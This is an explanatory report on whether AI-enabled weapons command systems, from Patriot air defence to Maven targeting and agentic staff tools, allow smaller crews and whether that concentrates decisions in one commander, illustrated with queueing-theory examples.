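# Fewer Operators in AI-Enabled Weapons Command Systems and the Risk of Centralising Decisions in One Commander

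## Who does what in a weapons command system

A weapons command system consists of the people, software and communications that turn sensor data into decisions to use weapons. Examples include a cell that picks targets for artillery, the operations room of a warship, and a truck-mounted shelter from which soldiers direct anti-aircraft missiles. Armed forces have used computers in these systems for decades, but software that learns from data is newer and may allow fewer people to do the same work. Whether reducing their number is wise depends largely on what those people do now.

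### Command, control and the right to fire

In military usage, "command" and "control" mean different things. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01* (2020), its field manual for air and missile defence, defines command as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment, and control as the regulation of forces to accomplish the mission as the commander intends. Command therefore includes judgement, leadership and responsibility for the result, while control covers the directing, reporting and correcting that follow from a decision. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes a battlegroup of 600 to 1,200 troops as having one commander and ten to fifteen staff who supply the control. An operator is a person below the commander who performs or supervises one part of that work, at a console or in a cell.

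An echelon is a level in the chain of command. In American ground-based air defence, the echelons run from team and platoon through battery, battalion and brigade to a headquarters for the whole theatre of war. Engagement authority is the right to order the use of a weapon against a particular target. It starts near the top with the joint force commander, who may delegate it downwards. Identification authority, the separate right to declare an unknown contact friendly, neutral or hostile, normally stays with the highest echelon that can manage the fight.

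One person can command a unit while another holds engagement authority over it. Army officers always command Army missile batteries, but an area air defence commander, who usually also runs the air component, controls the batteries' fire. A battery commander assigned to defend an airfield may therefore need permission to shoot at an aircraft above it. The U.S. Army concedes that this split "can appear problematic" and relies on the commanders' shared aim to overcome it.

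### One track, from radar to impact

On the evening of 23 June 2025, Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar that houses the forward headquarters of US forces in the Middle East. Most of the garrison had already left the base. General Dan Caine (2025) said in *Second Press Briefing on Operation Midnight Hammer* that roughly 44 American soldiers stayed to defend it with two batteries of Patriot, a truck-mounted surface-to-air missile system. A first lieutenant aged 25 or 26 directed the air battle inside a vehicle with four other people. Outside, a "hot crew" of one non-commissioned officer and four soldiers turned a key that gave the lieutenant control of the missiles. The crews expected to have about 120 seconds to succeed or fail.

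*Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes the work of Patriot crews in general console by console, which Caine did not do. It draws on interviews with 55 trainers and leaders and observation of two certification exercises. It covers the battery's control station, but the lieutenant at Al Udeid was the tactical director, a battalion post one echelon up. An older manual, the U.S. Army's *FM 44-100-2*, places the director and an assistant at two consoles in their own shelter.

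| Position | Where | Who usually fills it | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical director, with an assistant | Battalion control shelter | An officer (a first lieutenant at Al Udeid) | Runs the air battle for the battalion |
| Early warning operator | Beside the director at Al Udeid | An enlisted soldier | Warns of imminent attack |
| Tactical control officer | Battery control station | A lieutenant or warrant officer | Decides whether to fire, protects friendly aircraft, talks to the battalion |
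| Tactical control assistant | Battery control station | A sergeant or staff sergeant, sometimes someone more junior | Checks tracks, readies launchers, presses the "engage" switch |
| Communications operator | Battery control station | A specialist or private first class | Handles reports and logs critical actions |

When one of the Iranian missiles climbs into view, machines do most of the early work of surveillance and detection. A Patriot radar covers only a sector of the sky, so people choose beforehand where to point it. At Al Udeid, a higher headquarters ordered the batteries to point north as the sun was setting. The radar picks up the object, and software joins its successive positions into a track, which the crew sees on a screen. Corporal Charlie Cox, a senior tactical control assistant, told U.S. Air Forces Central that the radar detects, identifies, classifies and tracks objects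 and guides missiles. Other sensors also provide warning. *For air defense Soldiers, ‘If it flies, it dies’* (Murry, 2026) describes the soldiers who run the Sentinel radar, which detects, tracks and classifies aircraft, missiles and larger drones. For small drones, these soldiers depend on short-range radars belonging to other services.

Identification is harder, because the software must establish what kind of object the track is, and whether it is real or a decoy, before anyone can settle whose it is. A ballistic missile can be recognised by its trajectory. Aircraft can be harder to identify because both sides may fly the same type, and the crew then has to weigh the aircraft's behaviour, route and electronic reply to a friend-or-foe query. The three people in the battery's control station judge whether they may engage the track. Their judgement matters because the software can be wrong.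 Graves and colleagues report that Patriot units made eleven engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of which hit friendly aircraft and caused three aircrew casualties. The system had classified an American F/A-18 as an incoming missile and a British Tornado as a missile of the kind that homes in on radars.

The next step is to rank the threats, which the Army calls threat evaluation. The ranking depends on where each missile will land, what is there, and how soon it will arrive. A computer is well suited to this calculation, but the calculation relies on a value judgement that people make days or weeks earlier, when the joint force commander approves a list of places to defend in order of priority. Planners draw up that list by asking how critical each place is to the campaign, how easily it could recover from an attack, and how likely an attack is.

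Weapon assignment pairs the track with a launcher and, where needed, a radar to guide the interceptor. Someone must also decide how many interceptors to fire and when. If there is time, the crew can fire once and check the result before firing again; otherwise it fires two interceptors almost together, or one after another at a fixed interval. Today each type of system largely fights with its own radars and launchers. *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* (Pierce, 2025) describes an October 2025 firing in which soldiers used IBCS, the Army's newer command network, which is meant to connect these systems. Connecting them increases both the choice of weapons and the number of headquarters that could make that choice. The Army expects brigade and theatre commanders to gain the means to direct radars themselves and, when circumstances require it, to hold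 engagement authority.

Someone must then give permission to fire. Under centralised control, the crew asks a higher echelon before each engagement. Under decentralised control, the crew goes ahead while the higher echelon watches and steps in only when needed, for instance to stop two batteries firing at the same target. If a unit loses all contact with its headquarters, its own commander decides under the standing rules. Those rules include a status for the whole area, which can be "weapons hold" (fire only in self-defence or on orders), "weapons tight" (fire only on tracks identified as hostile) or "weapons free" (fire on anything not positively identified as friendly). When the target is an aircraft, a Patriot crew typically waits for an order by voice or data link. With two minutes' warning of a missile, there is little time to wait for an order, so commanders must decide most of what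 the crew is permitted to do before the track appears.

US commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, so the superiors of the lieutenant at Al Udeid remained answerable for what happened there. Caine's description of the lieutenant as "the sole person responsible to defend this base" fairly conveys the strain but overstates the lieutenant's formal responsibility.

The person who decides to fire is usually not the one who fires. The tactical control officer authorises the launch and, as the Fort Sill Tribune's *MOS 14E* (2019) explains, an enlisted soldier launches the missile. That soldier, the tactical control assistant, switches the launchers from "standby" to "operate" and presses "engage". Patriot also has an automatic mode, in which the system engages without that action and the crew stops any engagement it does not want. Afterwards, the assistant tracks the impacts and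 counts the missiles spent, and the officer decides whether to shoot again. The result of an engagement can be hard to judge. Caine acknowledged reports that something had got through at Al Udeid, and described a sky full of debris from interceptors, boosters and targets.

The number of people in this chain varies. A U.S. Army manual lists five functions for any air-defence control crew: managing the battle, keeping the air picture clear, identifying tracks, controlling weapons and maintaining the network. One person may perform several functions when the pace allows. When the pace quickens, the manual allows a function to be split, so that one operator handles ballistic missiles and another handles aircraft, for example. Under present doctrine, a heavier attack therefore calls for more people at the consoles. Plans for smaller crews depend on software doing the extra work.

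### Software that advises and weapons that act

Arguments about military AI often confuse three kinds of machine. One is the decision-support system, which finds, ranks or recommends, and leaves the decision to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on decision trees that engineers built by hand. Current ones learn from data. MetaConstellation, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite, radar and social-media feeds and picks out objects such as vehicles. Palantir says it also alerts users when conditions they have set are met.

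A weapon under human supervision, such as Patriot in automatic mode, can carry out an engagement by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. The US Defense Department defined an autonomous weapon in 2023 as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, *Meaningful Human Command*, 2026). The line between supervision and autonomy is thin, because a supervisor with no time to step in adds little to what the machine would have done alone. Hepworth and colleagues treat autonomy as a spectrum for this sort of reason. The same Patriot battery can move along that spectrum in an evening, from advising its crew to firing unless they object. In the Army's air-defence manual, however, "autonomous operations" means soldiers who have lost contact with headquarters and are deciding for themselves.

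Wood and colleagues argue that an objection to one kind of system does not necessarily apply to another, and this is true of decision-support systems and autonomous weapons. The worry about a decision-support system is that a tired officer will approve its recommendations without checking them. Nobody approves an autonomous weapon's individual shots, so the worry there concerns whoever set its limits and deployed it.

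### Overload, centralisation and delegation

Task saturation occurs when tasks arrive faster than a person can handle them, so that some are dropped, delayed or approved without examination. In *Modeling of Cognitive Loading aboard Naval Surface Combatants*, Iversen and DiVita (2019) give the example of the tactical action officer, who fights a US warship from its operations room. This officer may have to follow a radar terminal, an audio handset, a chat window, several web pages and a radio channel at once, none of them connected to the others. They state that this flow can overwhelm the officer in combat, but they had not measured the effect. They report that naval exercises yield one or two usable data points a year, and they were building a simulation to fill the gap.

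Centralisation can be formal or de facto. It is formal when the rules reserve decisions to one commander, as when an area air defence commander orders that no battery may fire on an aircraft without permission from above. It is de facto when one commander ends up making the decisions even though the rules haven't changed. The article on The Cove describes a hypothetical battlegroup commander who has trained for years with an AI adviser but has known the human intelligence officer for only a few weeks. When the two disagree about the enemy's plans, the commander trusts the software, and over time the staff lose their say without any order removing it. The article calls this drift "likely, even inevitable". The scenario is a plausible thought experiment, but there is not yet evidence from any headquarters that the drift is inevitable.

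Delegation means giving a subordinate the authority to decide within stated limits, while the superior stays responsible. For example, when an air battle intensifies, an American commander may let the leaders of Avenger teams, which fire short-range missiles from a light vehicle, engage aircraft on their own judgement. Mission command is the wider doctrine behind this, in which superiors state the aim and the limits, and subordinates choose how to act. A platoon leader supporting an armoured task force, for example, learns what the task force commander intends and then decides where to put the launchers. Hepworth and colleagues trace the idea to the Prussian army about 150 years ago. NATO has adopted it as its overarching philosophy of command, though member armies practise it quite differently. The U.S. Air Force's own formula, in *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1* (2021), is "Centralized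 Command—Distributed Control—Decentralized Execution".

Air defence fits the doctrine awkwardly. The rules of engagement prescribe the exact conditions for firing, and the U.S. Army notes that these rules allow the area commander to retain control of the air battle. A lieutenant who gives the order to fire may be carrying out choices that a general made weeks before. Assessing whether AI moves decisions up or down the chain of command therefore requires looking at who sets the conditions for firing as well as who gives the order.

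### The dispute

Software already finds and tracks targets and helps to sort them, and each handover between people uses up part of the two minutes. A smaller crew may therefore respond faster, but someone must still decide. Supporters of smaller crews, including US Army planners, argue that machines can take over enough console work for fewer operators to respond sooner and handle larger attacks. Critics answer that the people who remain will have more tasks than they can handle, and that decisions will accumulate with a single commander whether or not the rules require it. Advocates of AI-assisted delegation reply that software can distribute tasks as a battle unfolds. They add that commanders could delegate more authority to lower levels if referral rules made the software stop and pass hard cases to a person or a higher echelon.

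## The case for fewer operators and faster response

In 2025 Major General Frank Lozano, who ran the office that buys the US Army's missiles and air-defence equipment, argued publicly for smaller crews. Other supporters point to artillery exercises, planning trials and studies of headquarters. Their evidence that software speeds up the work is stronger than their evidence that fewer people can do it.

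### Smaller crews for air defence

Lozano told Defense News in March 2025 that the Army hoped to contribute AI-enabled fire control to Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield for the United States, to "reduce the manpower footprint". The Army also hoped to contribute more autonomous systems and more remotely operated equipment that would no longer need separate operators and maintainers for each item.

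These measures would remove people with different jobs. A launcher usually has a crew of at least two or three soldiers. For Golden Dome, Lozano suggested putting the missiles in containers or in the ground, with remote testing and status checks perhaps every couple of weeks. A launcher crew looks after the weapon and does not choose its targets, so removing the crew would not change who decides to fire. AI fire control is more contentious because it would replace soldiers at the consoles, who identify tracks and authorise launches.

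Lozano also described how the Army would replace them. It would first define what people do at the launching stations and at every terminal in a fire-control centre that uses IBCS, the Army's new command network. It would then identify the data behind each action, write a "decision rubric" for getting from the data to a decision, and code AI algorithms to apply it. Some of this work is routine. Lozano told the French defence company Safran, for example, that he wanted to spare people from checking that timing data agreed with satellite time. For more important decisions, he wanted "trigger points" at which the software would reach the limit of its authority and return the decision to a person.

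Such trigger points are referral rules, and how far the Army can safely reduce the control centre's crew depends on how often they apply. On a quiet night the software might refer one track an hour. In a large attack with many ambiguous tracks, it could refer dozens within minutes to a crew the Army had sized for quiet nights.

At the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army in October 2025, Lozano tied the argument to large attacks. Defense One's *The Army wants AI to help man artillery and air defense units* quotes him as saying that AI fire control, and "even minimal manning in some of these engagement operations centers", would be key to winning future fights. Many threats arriving together produce more data than a crew can process, and Lozano expected software to let fewer people process it and spend less time doing so. He also wanted to lighten soldiers' mental load.

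Other supporters have gone further. An executive named Wald at Booz Allen Hamilton, a large defence contractor, told an audience that AI could cut the people needed for fire control "from a dozen to, you know, two men in a can" (Defense One, 2025). The two would supervise software that recommended which interceptors to use, whereas the dozen now take an active part. Wald was describing a vision and cited no trial in which two people had done the work of twelve. Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, argues that defence against hypersonic salvos and massed missile attacks requires command systems that make decisions without any human input (Sherman, 2025). Porter's argument is based on the time available, so it would apply even if the Army had operators to spare.

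The Army's smaller crews were still only planned in late 2026. Lozano had scheduled them after the missile defence of Guam, which the Army expected to bring into operation in about 2027. The tests for Guam would run through 2026, and the test campaign would then turn to adding AI and autonomy for Golden Dome. The Army had opened talks with Anduril, an American defence company that had just bought the developer of the IBCS fire-control software. In October 2025, however, Lozano said the Army would "continue to wait for technology to completely catch up" in the near term.

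Lozano has since gained more power to push the idea. He is now a lieutenant general and has headed all of the Army's missile and artillery purchasing since November 2025. At the *Strategic Landpower Dialogue* (2026), an event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, he said that the people who write requirements, direct research, plan budgets and sign contracts now all work for him.

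Seck (2026) reports in *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* that Lieutenant General John Rafferty, head of the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, confirmed in October that the Army had "earmarked" an air-defence unit for Golden Dome. Rafferty would not name the unit, but said it could meet the shield's demands "when the systems are fielded". Outsiders cannot easily check what crew the planners have in mind, because General Michael Guetlein, who leads Golden Dome, has briefed companies on its architecture only in classified sessions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*.

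### Twenty people against two thousand

A headcount is available for the Maven Smart System, which soldiers already use for artillery targeting. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed this decision-support system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. It gathers images and other data from satellites and sensors, and its computer-vision software highlights possible targets. It then carries a strike request from the intelligence analyst to the person who chooses targets, on to the firing unit, and back to analysts who assess the damage. Without it, soldiers do most of these steps by hand, including matching munitions to targets and seeking permission to fire.

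Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps had "roughly 20 people in its targeting cell", while the Iraq cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

Probasco does not specify which measure of performance the corps matched. It could be the number of targets processed per hour, the time from detection to firing, or the share of targets correctly identified, and a cell might match its predecessor on one but fall short on another. Her study examined how the military and its contractors built Maven, and she considered the details of the system unsuitable for publication. Her team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon intelligence officials and contractors between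 June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. Many of them had helped build the system and had reason to think well of it.

The conditions differed too. Scarlet Dragon exercises begin with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. The Iraq cell dealt with real targets in a war, where mistakes could kill civilians or friendly troops.

The two headcounts may not measure the same thing either. The figure of 20 covers people in the cell, while the figure of more than 2,000 appears to cover everyone whose work supported one. Maven also depends on people outside the cell. At least 21 software and AI companies took part in its development, and developers revised it in 90-day cycles. They improved one algorithm after soldiers told them that changing weather had made it less accurate. A count of everyone from whom the corps's cell "benefitted" would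 include these developers and probably the people who run the satellites. The 2,000 may also have done work other than targeting.

Maven probably saves labour, because it automates handovers that once took many people and a lot of retyping. But the ratio of one to a hundred is a poor guide to how much labour it saves.

Army leaders also hope to use Maven to reach 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. If a cell of 20 shared the work equally, each member would have 72 seconds per decision with one person assigned to each, or 36 seconds with two. When Probasco wrote, the corps's exercises had not settled whether anyone can examine a target properly at that pace.

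The Pentagon has committed itself to Maven. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) describes a memo in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg set out to make Maven a "program of record", a status that brings stable funding. Every US regional command already used it. Such wide adoption suggests that commanders find Maven useful, though a headquarters can adopt it without cutting any posts.

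### Battle plans in under a minute

The US Air Force has compared people and software more directly. In 2025 it ran three trials called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The third took place that September at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. The participants had to produce "courses of action", outline plans stating which aircraft, weapons and supporting forces to use, by which route and when.

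Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* is the Air Force's own account. Six companies and one Air Force team supplied software, and the operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. The software produced plans in under a minute, and evaluators judged 97 per cent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid. People working without it typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, described the software as up to 90 per cent faster, although a fall from 19 minutes to under one is a cut of about 95 per cent.

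The 97 per cent figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent figure is for the human plans in general. Henley gives no score for the other tools or for the best human team, so the gap between typical software and typical people could be much smaller.

Ohlund described other limits of the comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, including spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. The company with the winning tool had reworked all of it beforehand, standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form its software could use. In a war, somebody would have to keep doing that work as the facts changed, and a fair staff count would include them.

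The organisers had also chosen problems outside the operators' normal training. Most of the operators knew air operations, but the scenarios included an unexplained electromagnetic signal and a disabled navy ship adrift. One junior participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators worked under deliberate time pressure on unfamiliar, unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks, and often forgot or misremembered what they had read. These conditions make 48 per cent a weak estimate of how an experienced staff performs at its usual work, although the test was not unreasonable, since real wars also present unfamiliar problems to tired people.

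The simulation could not fully represent weather, which made the test easier for the software. Human organisers announced closed airfields and delays by hand instead. This matters because some tools had made mistakes over weather in the previous trial, DASH 2. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the software in that trial produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. Some of the software's plans would not have worked. A general on the programme described the errors as subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the conditions, and blamed the schedule, which had given the companies only two weeks to build their tools.

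Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, the official account of DASH 2, rates the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". Software with that rating can still produce plans that fail, because people working under pressure do too. The same account reports that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. A person who spent one minute checking each of one company's solutions would need more than 100 hours. Faster planning software therefore requires either a reliable way to discard bad plans or more people to check the plans.

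The DASH trials are good evidence that software can help planners produce more options sooner, but they did not test smaller staffs. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing a plan. Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told the Air Force that some of the output was "about 80% solutions" and that "the AI didn't replace us".

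### AI agents in the headquarters

The Pentagon began a larger effort of this kind, called Agent Network, in June 2026. Its AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks on a user's behalf, continuously search intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders. The Department of War (the US defence department's current name) promised those options "within seconds" in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The contractors include Palantir, whose software underpins Maven, and Lumbra, which was founded to coordinate AI agents. CDAO says the project covers everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding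 a target to striking it).

The department said that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. It claimed faster decisions but not smaller staffs. New agents may even create work. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports that a defence intelligence security official from outside the project described great enthusiasm for building agents across the department, but acknowledged that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge.

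In *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) argue explicitly for smaller headquarters. Modern staffs still follow a pattern from Napoleon's time, with separate sections for functions such as personnel, intelligence, operations and logistics. Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that these staffs have grown as they split complex work into ever more processes, and are now too slow. A few highly trained officers working with AI agents could plan, act and reassess more quickly. The commander would gain time to think, and an outnumbered force could use speed to offset some of its disadvantage in size.

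The study compared three staff designs. In the "networked" staff, each section keeps a small team and gains an AI agent. In the "relational" staff, groups of agents draw up competing plans, and a very small number of people, perhaps only the commander, choose among them. The "adaptive" staff is between the two in size. Its officers work with a planning agent, and other agents keep revising its plans as conditions change.

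Although the study describes its method as wargaming, no staff of any design fought a simulated battle. The researchers loaded more than 200 texts on military staffs, sociology, and American and Chinese doctrine into a software platform. They then asked three language models (ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude) to assess how each design would cope with a Chinese blockade, a missile and air strike campaign, and a landing. Three workshops, each with about ten experienced officers, discussed the output. The models also gave each design 90 scores, with these averages:

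| Design | Relative number of people | Blockade | Strike campaign | Landing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | Most | 3.37 | 4.10 | 3.30 | 3.59 |
| Relational | Fewest | 3.60 | 3.50 | 4.60 | 3.90 |
| Adaptive | In between | 4.07 | 4.40 | 4.23 | 4.39 |

The adaptive staff scored highest overall, and the relational staff scored highest in the landing scenario. The adaptive staff's overall average of 4.39 looks wrong, since its three scenario averages give a mean of about 4.23, but correcting it would not change the overall order. A statistical test found significant differences between the designs, but this shows only that the models tended to prefer one description to another, not that the preferred staff would fight better.

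The design with the fewest people did not come first overall, so smaller was not always better even by the models' scores. The study also reports that smaller staffs "consistently generated more viable options faster than larger legacy organizations". The models did not score any existing staff, so their scores cannot support that comparison. Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative" and want Congress to direct several years of wargames between competing staff designs, which would be a much better test.

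The study's sponsor had a stake in the subject. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* (Jensen and Strohmeyer), the summary of the study from the think tank CSIS, lists CDAO, the office that now leads Agent Network, as the only direct sponsor. Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which makes the platform the researchers used, and previously ran experiments at CDAO. These ties are a reason to want someone else to run the wargames, though they do not make the argument wrong.

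### Fewer people or faster people

Supporters give several reasons for smaller crews, but one of them, the danger of mass attack, is mainly a reason for faster response. Lozano observed in July 2026 that an enemy might build 500 cheap drones in a garage and have only 200 of them work, which could still be devastating if all 200 arrived. Defenders would have to identify and assign many tracks quickly. Software that does this would help a crew of ten as well as a crew of three, and current US doctrine adds console operators when an attack grows heavier.

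The threat of mass attack is a reason to use fewer operators only if operators slow one another down. They sometimes do, because each handover takes time and a crew may have only two minutes, as at Al Udeid. That delay is a good reason to remove steps between detection and firing, but a weaker reason to remove operators, because those freed from a step could watch for misidentified aircraft or take over some of the tracks that the software refers to humans.

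The cost argument, by contrast, does depend on having fewer people. An official quoted in Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026) reasoned that autonomy "will help us reduce our manning" and so lower the cost of operating Golden Dome. Staffing is a particular concern because the system would have to guard a whole country at all hours. Staffing one console day and night takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks, before leave and training. A system that halved the crew would save money even if it responded no faster. The saving would be smaller than the cut in headcount suggests if the Army then paid contractors to prepare data, update algorithms and maintain the remote links.

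A shortage of recruits would also be a reason to reduce the number of soldiers needed, although Lozano did not cite one in his reported remarks of March and October 2025. Whether AI would relieve a shortage depends on which people the Army struggles to recruit. Launchers that need no permanent crew would free up junior soldiers, but the small staffs that Jensen and Strohmeyer propose need officers who understand data analysis, AI and military planning, and who can take over when the networks fail. An army that cut many junior posts it could fill might be unable to fill the few new officer posts it created.

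Another problem is that a headquarters with too many people in one place is hard to hide. Jensen and Strohmeyer warn that China's armed forces plan to attack American command networks early, and that a staff which is not spread out might not survive the opening salvo. A staff can be spread out without being made smaller. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* describes an exercise in which a division split its command post into separate nodes that blended into the terrain and kept in touch while on the move. An article in Military Strategy Magazine likewise treats scattering command posts for survival and reorganising staffs for speed as separate needs. A smaller staff is still easier to scatter and conceal, but each part has fewer people to fall back on if it loses contact with the rest.

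The aims can also compete. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, then head of Space and Missile Defense Command, linked AI to both a lighter mental load for soldiers and a leaner force. Lozano named the same two goals. If software takes over 40 per cent of the work of a ten-person control centre and the Army keeps all ten people, each has 40 per cent less to do. If it keeps six, each has as much to do as before, and if it keeps four, each has 50 per cent more. Each soldier's load falls only if the Army cuts the crew by a smaller percentage than the software cuts the work.

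## The argument that decisions will concentrate in one commander

Critics expect any extra work left to a smaller crew to be shared unevenly. Anyone in a targeting cell can examine a target, but only someone with engagement authority can approve a strike on it, so that person faces a growing number of decisions. The critics are predicting de facto centralisation, since no rule has to change for this to happen.

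The argument has five premises:

1. AI multiplies the options that need a decision.
2. The authority to approve those options does not multiply with them.
3. The staff who used to filter and challenge the options have gone.
4. Whatever nobody has filtered goes to whoever holds the authority.
5. A complete live picture tempts that person to intervene in matters that subordinates could settle.

The argument about overload depends on all of the first four. A commander can cope if the options do not multiply, if other people also receive authority, if a staff still discards the weak options, or if the unfiltered ones go somewhere else. The live picture can separately concentrate decisions in one commander. A general who can watch a platoon by video may take over its decisions even with a full staff and a light workload, and generals did this before armies had AI to generate options.

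### More options, the same authority

The US Army expects its commanders to have more to manage, partly because of drones. In the summer of 2025 it asked companies for AI tools to ease the "cognitive burden" on commanders who run crowded airspace, Defense One reported in *As drones proliferate, the Army wants AI to help with air operations*. The Army attributed this burden to the growing scale, speed and complexity of operations, according to Breaking Defense's *Army seeks AI/ML tools to tame crowded airspace under NGC2 push*.

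AI could increase or reduce the number of problems that reach a commander. Software that finds more targets increases it, while software that spots two aircraft on conflicting paths and reroutes one of them reduces it. Software that writes ten plans for one problem gives the commander more to read but still only one decision. An increase is most plausible in targeting and air defence, where each new track may need its own approval, and less plausible in campaign planning.

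Commanders can share authority more easily than the argument assumes. A commander can give it to ten subordinates in one order, and at Al Udeid a lieutenant directed the air battle. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) describes command and control as a distributed responsibility with no single moral decision maker, and counts the choice to delegate as a moral decision. The number of people with authority stays fixed only when something stops a superior from sharing it, such as a rule that reserves certain strikes to a general, or distrust of junior officers. The smallest of the staffs that Jensen and Strohmeyer compared might prevent sharing by design, with only the commander choosing among the AI agents' plans.

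The staff matter because they settle much more than they formally decide. For example, when an intelligence officer rejects a doubtful target, the commander never sees it. Supporters of smaller staffs reply that big ones cause other problems. Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures that haven't changed much* (2025), by one of the researchers behind the study of staff designs, argues that oversized headquarters put mission command at risk. That is a fair point, since every section of a large headquarters can demand reports and approvals from the units below it, but it leaves open who would reject doubtful targets if the staff were smaller.

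Keeping the staff does not guarantee that anyone will challenge the software. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a wargame about the Pacific at the US Army War College in July 2025. One team used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran GPT-4o, a language model well behind those of late 2026. The first plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. After thirty minutes of play, the team realised the plan would not work, but one member still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The delay nearly made them lose the game. In an exercise earlier that month about a Chinese cyber-attack, students left Taiwan out of their policy proposals, and the software did not prompt them to consider it.

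Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal. A better model might have accounted for the resource limits, but better models could also make users more deferential by giving them fewer reasons for doubt. The overload argument is much the same whether the staff have left or have stopped objecting, because in both cases the commander is the first person to examine an option seriously.

The commander may not see every option, however, because software can also filter them. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that an AI agent choosing which sources to query gains decision rights, because it determines what information the commander can reason about. Programs that coordinate several agents also handle exchanges that staff officers used to manage. National Defense University's *Losing the Loop* argues that as systems become more autonomous,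 human influence moves back to the people who design, program and authorise them, and authority spreads across designers, commanders and operators. That conclusion is awkward for critics who expect decisions to concentrate in one commander.

On that view, the commander keeps the authority but loses some of the understanding needed to use it. An officer who approves the top three targets on a ranked list makes only part of the decision, because whoever wrote the ranking rule has already made much of it. This problem is serious, but it is different from decisions concentrating in one commander.

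### What happens in a queue

If twenty people shared the US Army's goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour and all had authority to approve targets, each would have 72 seconds per decision. If twenty people examined the targets but only one could approve them, that person would have 3.6 seconds for each decision.

These averages make the work look easier than it is, because decisions do not arrive at regular intervals. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can show the effect. The following example is an illustration and does not describe any real headquarters. Suppose that one approver takes a minute over the average decision and so can handle 60 an hour, a rate called μ. Decisions arrive at random, at an average rate of λ an hour. The mean time from a decision's arrival to its completion, including the minute of examination, is

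1 / (μ − λ) hours.

With 50 arrivals an hour, the result is a tenth of an hour, or 6 minutes. With 57, it is a third of an hour, or 20 minutes. The work has grown by 14 per cent and the delay has more than tripled, even though the approver is still idle 5 per cent of the time. An approver with so little slack takes a long time to catch up after several decisions arrive together. At 60 arrivals or more, the queue tends to keep growing.

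One staff officer might have settled about seven decisions an hour without involving the commander. In this example, losing that officer adds 14 minutes to the average decision.

Adding a second approver makes a surprisingly large difference. If two people with authority take decisions from the same queue, the mean time is 1 / [μ(1 − (λ/2μ)²)] hours, or about 1.3 minutes at 57 arrivals an hour. The table compares this with other ways of reducing the approver's load.

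| Arrangement | Decisions arriving per hour | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| One approver, one minute each | 50 | 6 minutes |
| One approver, one minute each | 57 | 20 minutes |
| One approver, after delegating 20 of the 57 | 37 | 2.6 minutes |
| Two approvers sharing the queue, one minute each | 57 | 1.3 minutes |
| One approver, 30 seconds each | 57 | Just under 1 minute |

Under the same assumptions, twenty approvers who each took a minute per decision could handle 1,000 decisions an hour, and each decision would take about 66 seconds on average, including waiting. A single approver working at the same speed would fall behind by 940 decisions every hour.

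The formulas assume that decisions arrive independently of one another and at a steady average rate, and that the time each one takes follows an exponential distribution, which varies widely around the average. They also assume that approvers work in order of arrival, that no decision expires, and that nobody tires. Real attacks break most of these assumptions. Missiles come in salvos, which lengthens the waits, and a crew with two minutes' warning would lose many chances to fire while its requests sat in the queue. A sensible commander would take urgent cases first, which would make the others wait longer. If every decision took exactly a minute, the mean time from arrival to decision at 57 arrivals an hour would fall from 20 minutes to about 10.5. The precise figures are therefore unreliable, but delay would still rise steeply as an approver neared full capacity.

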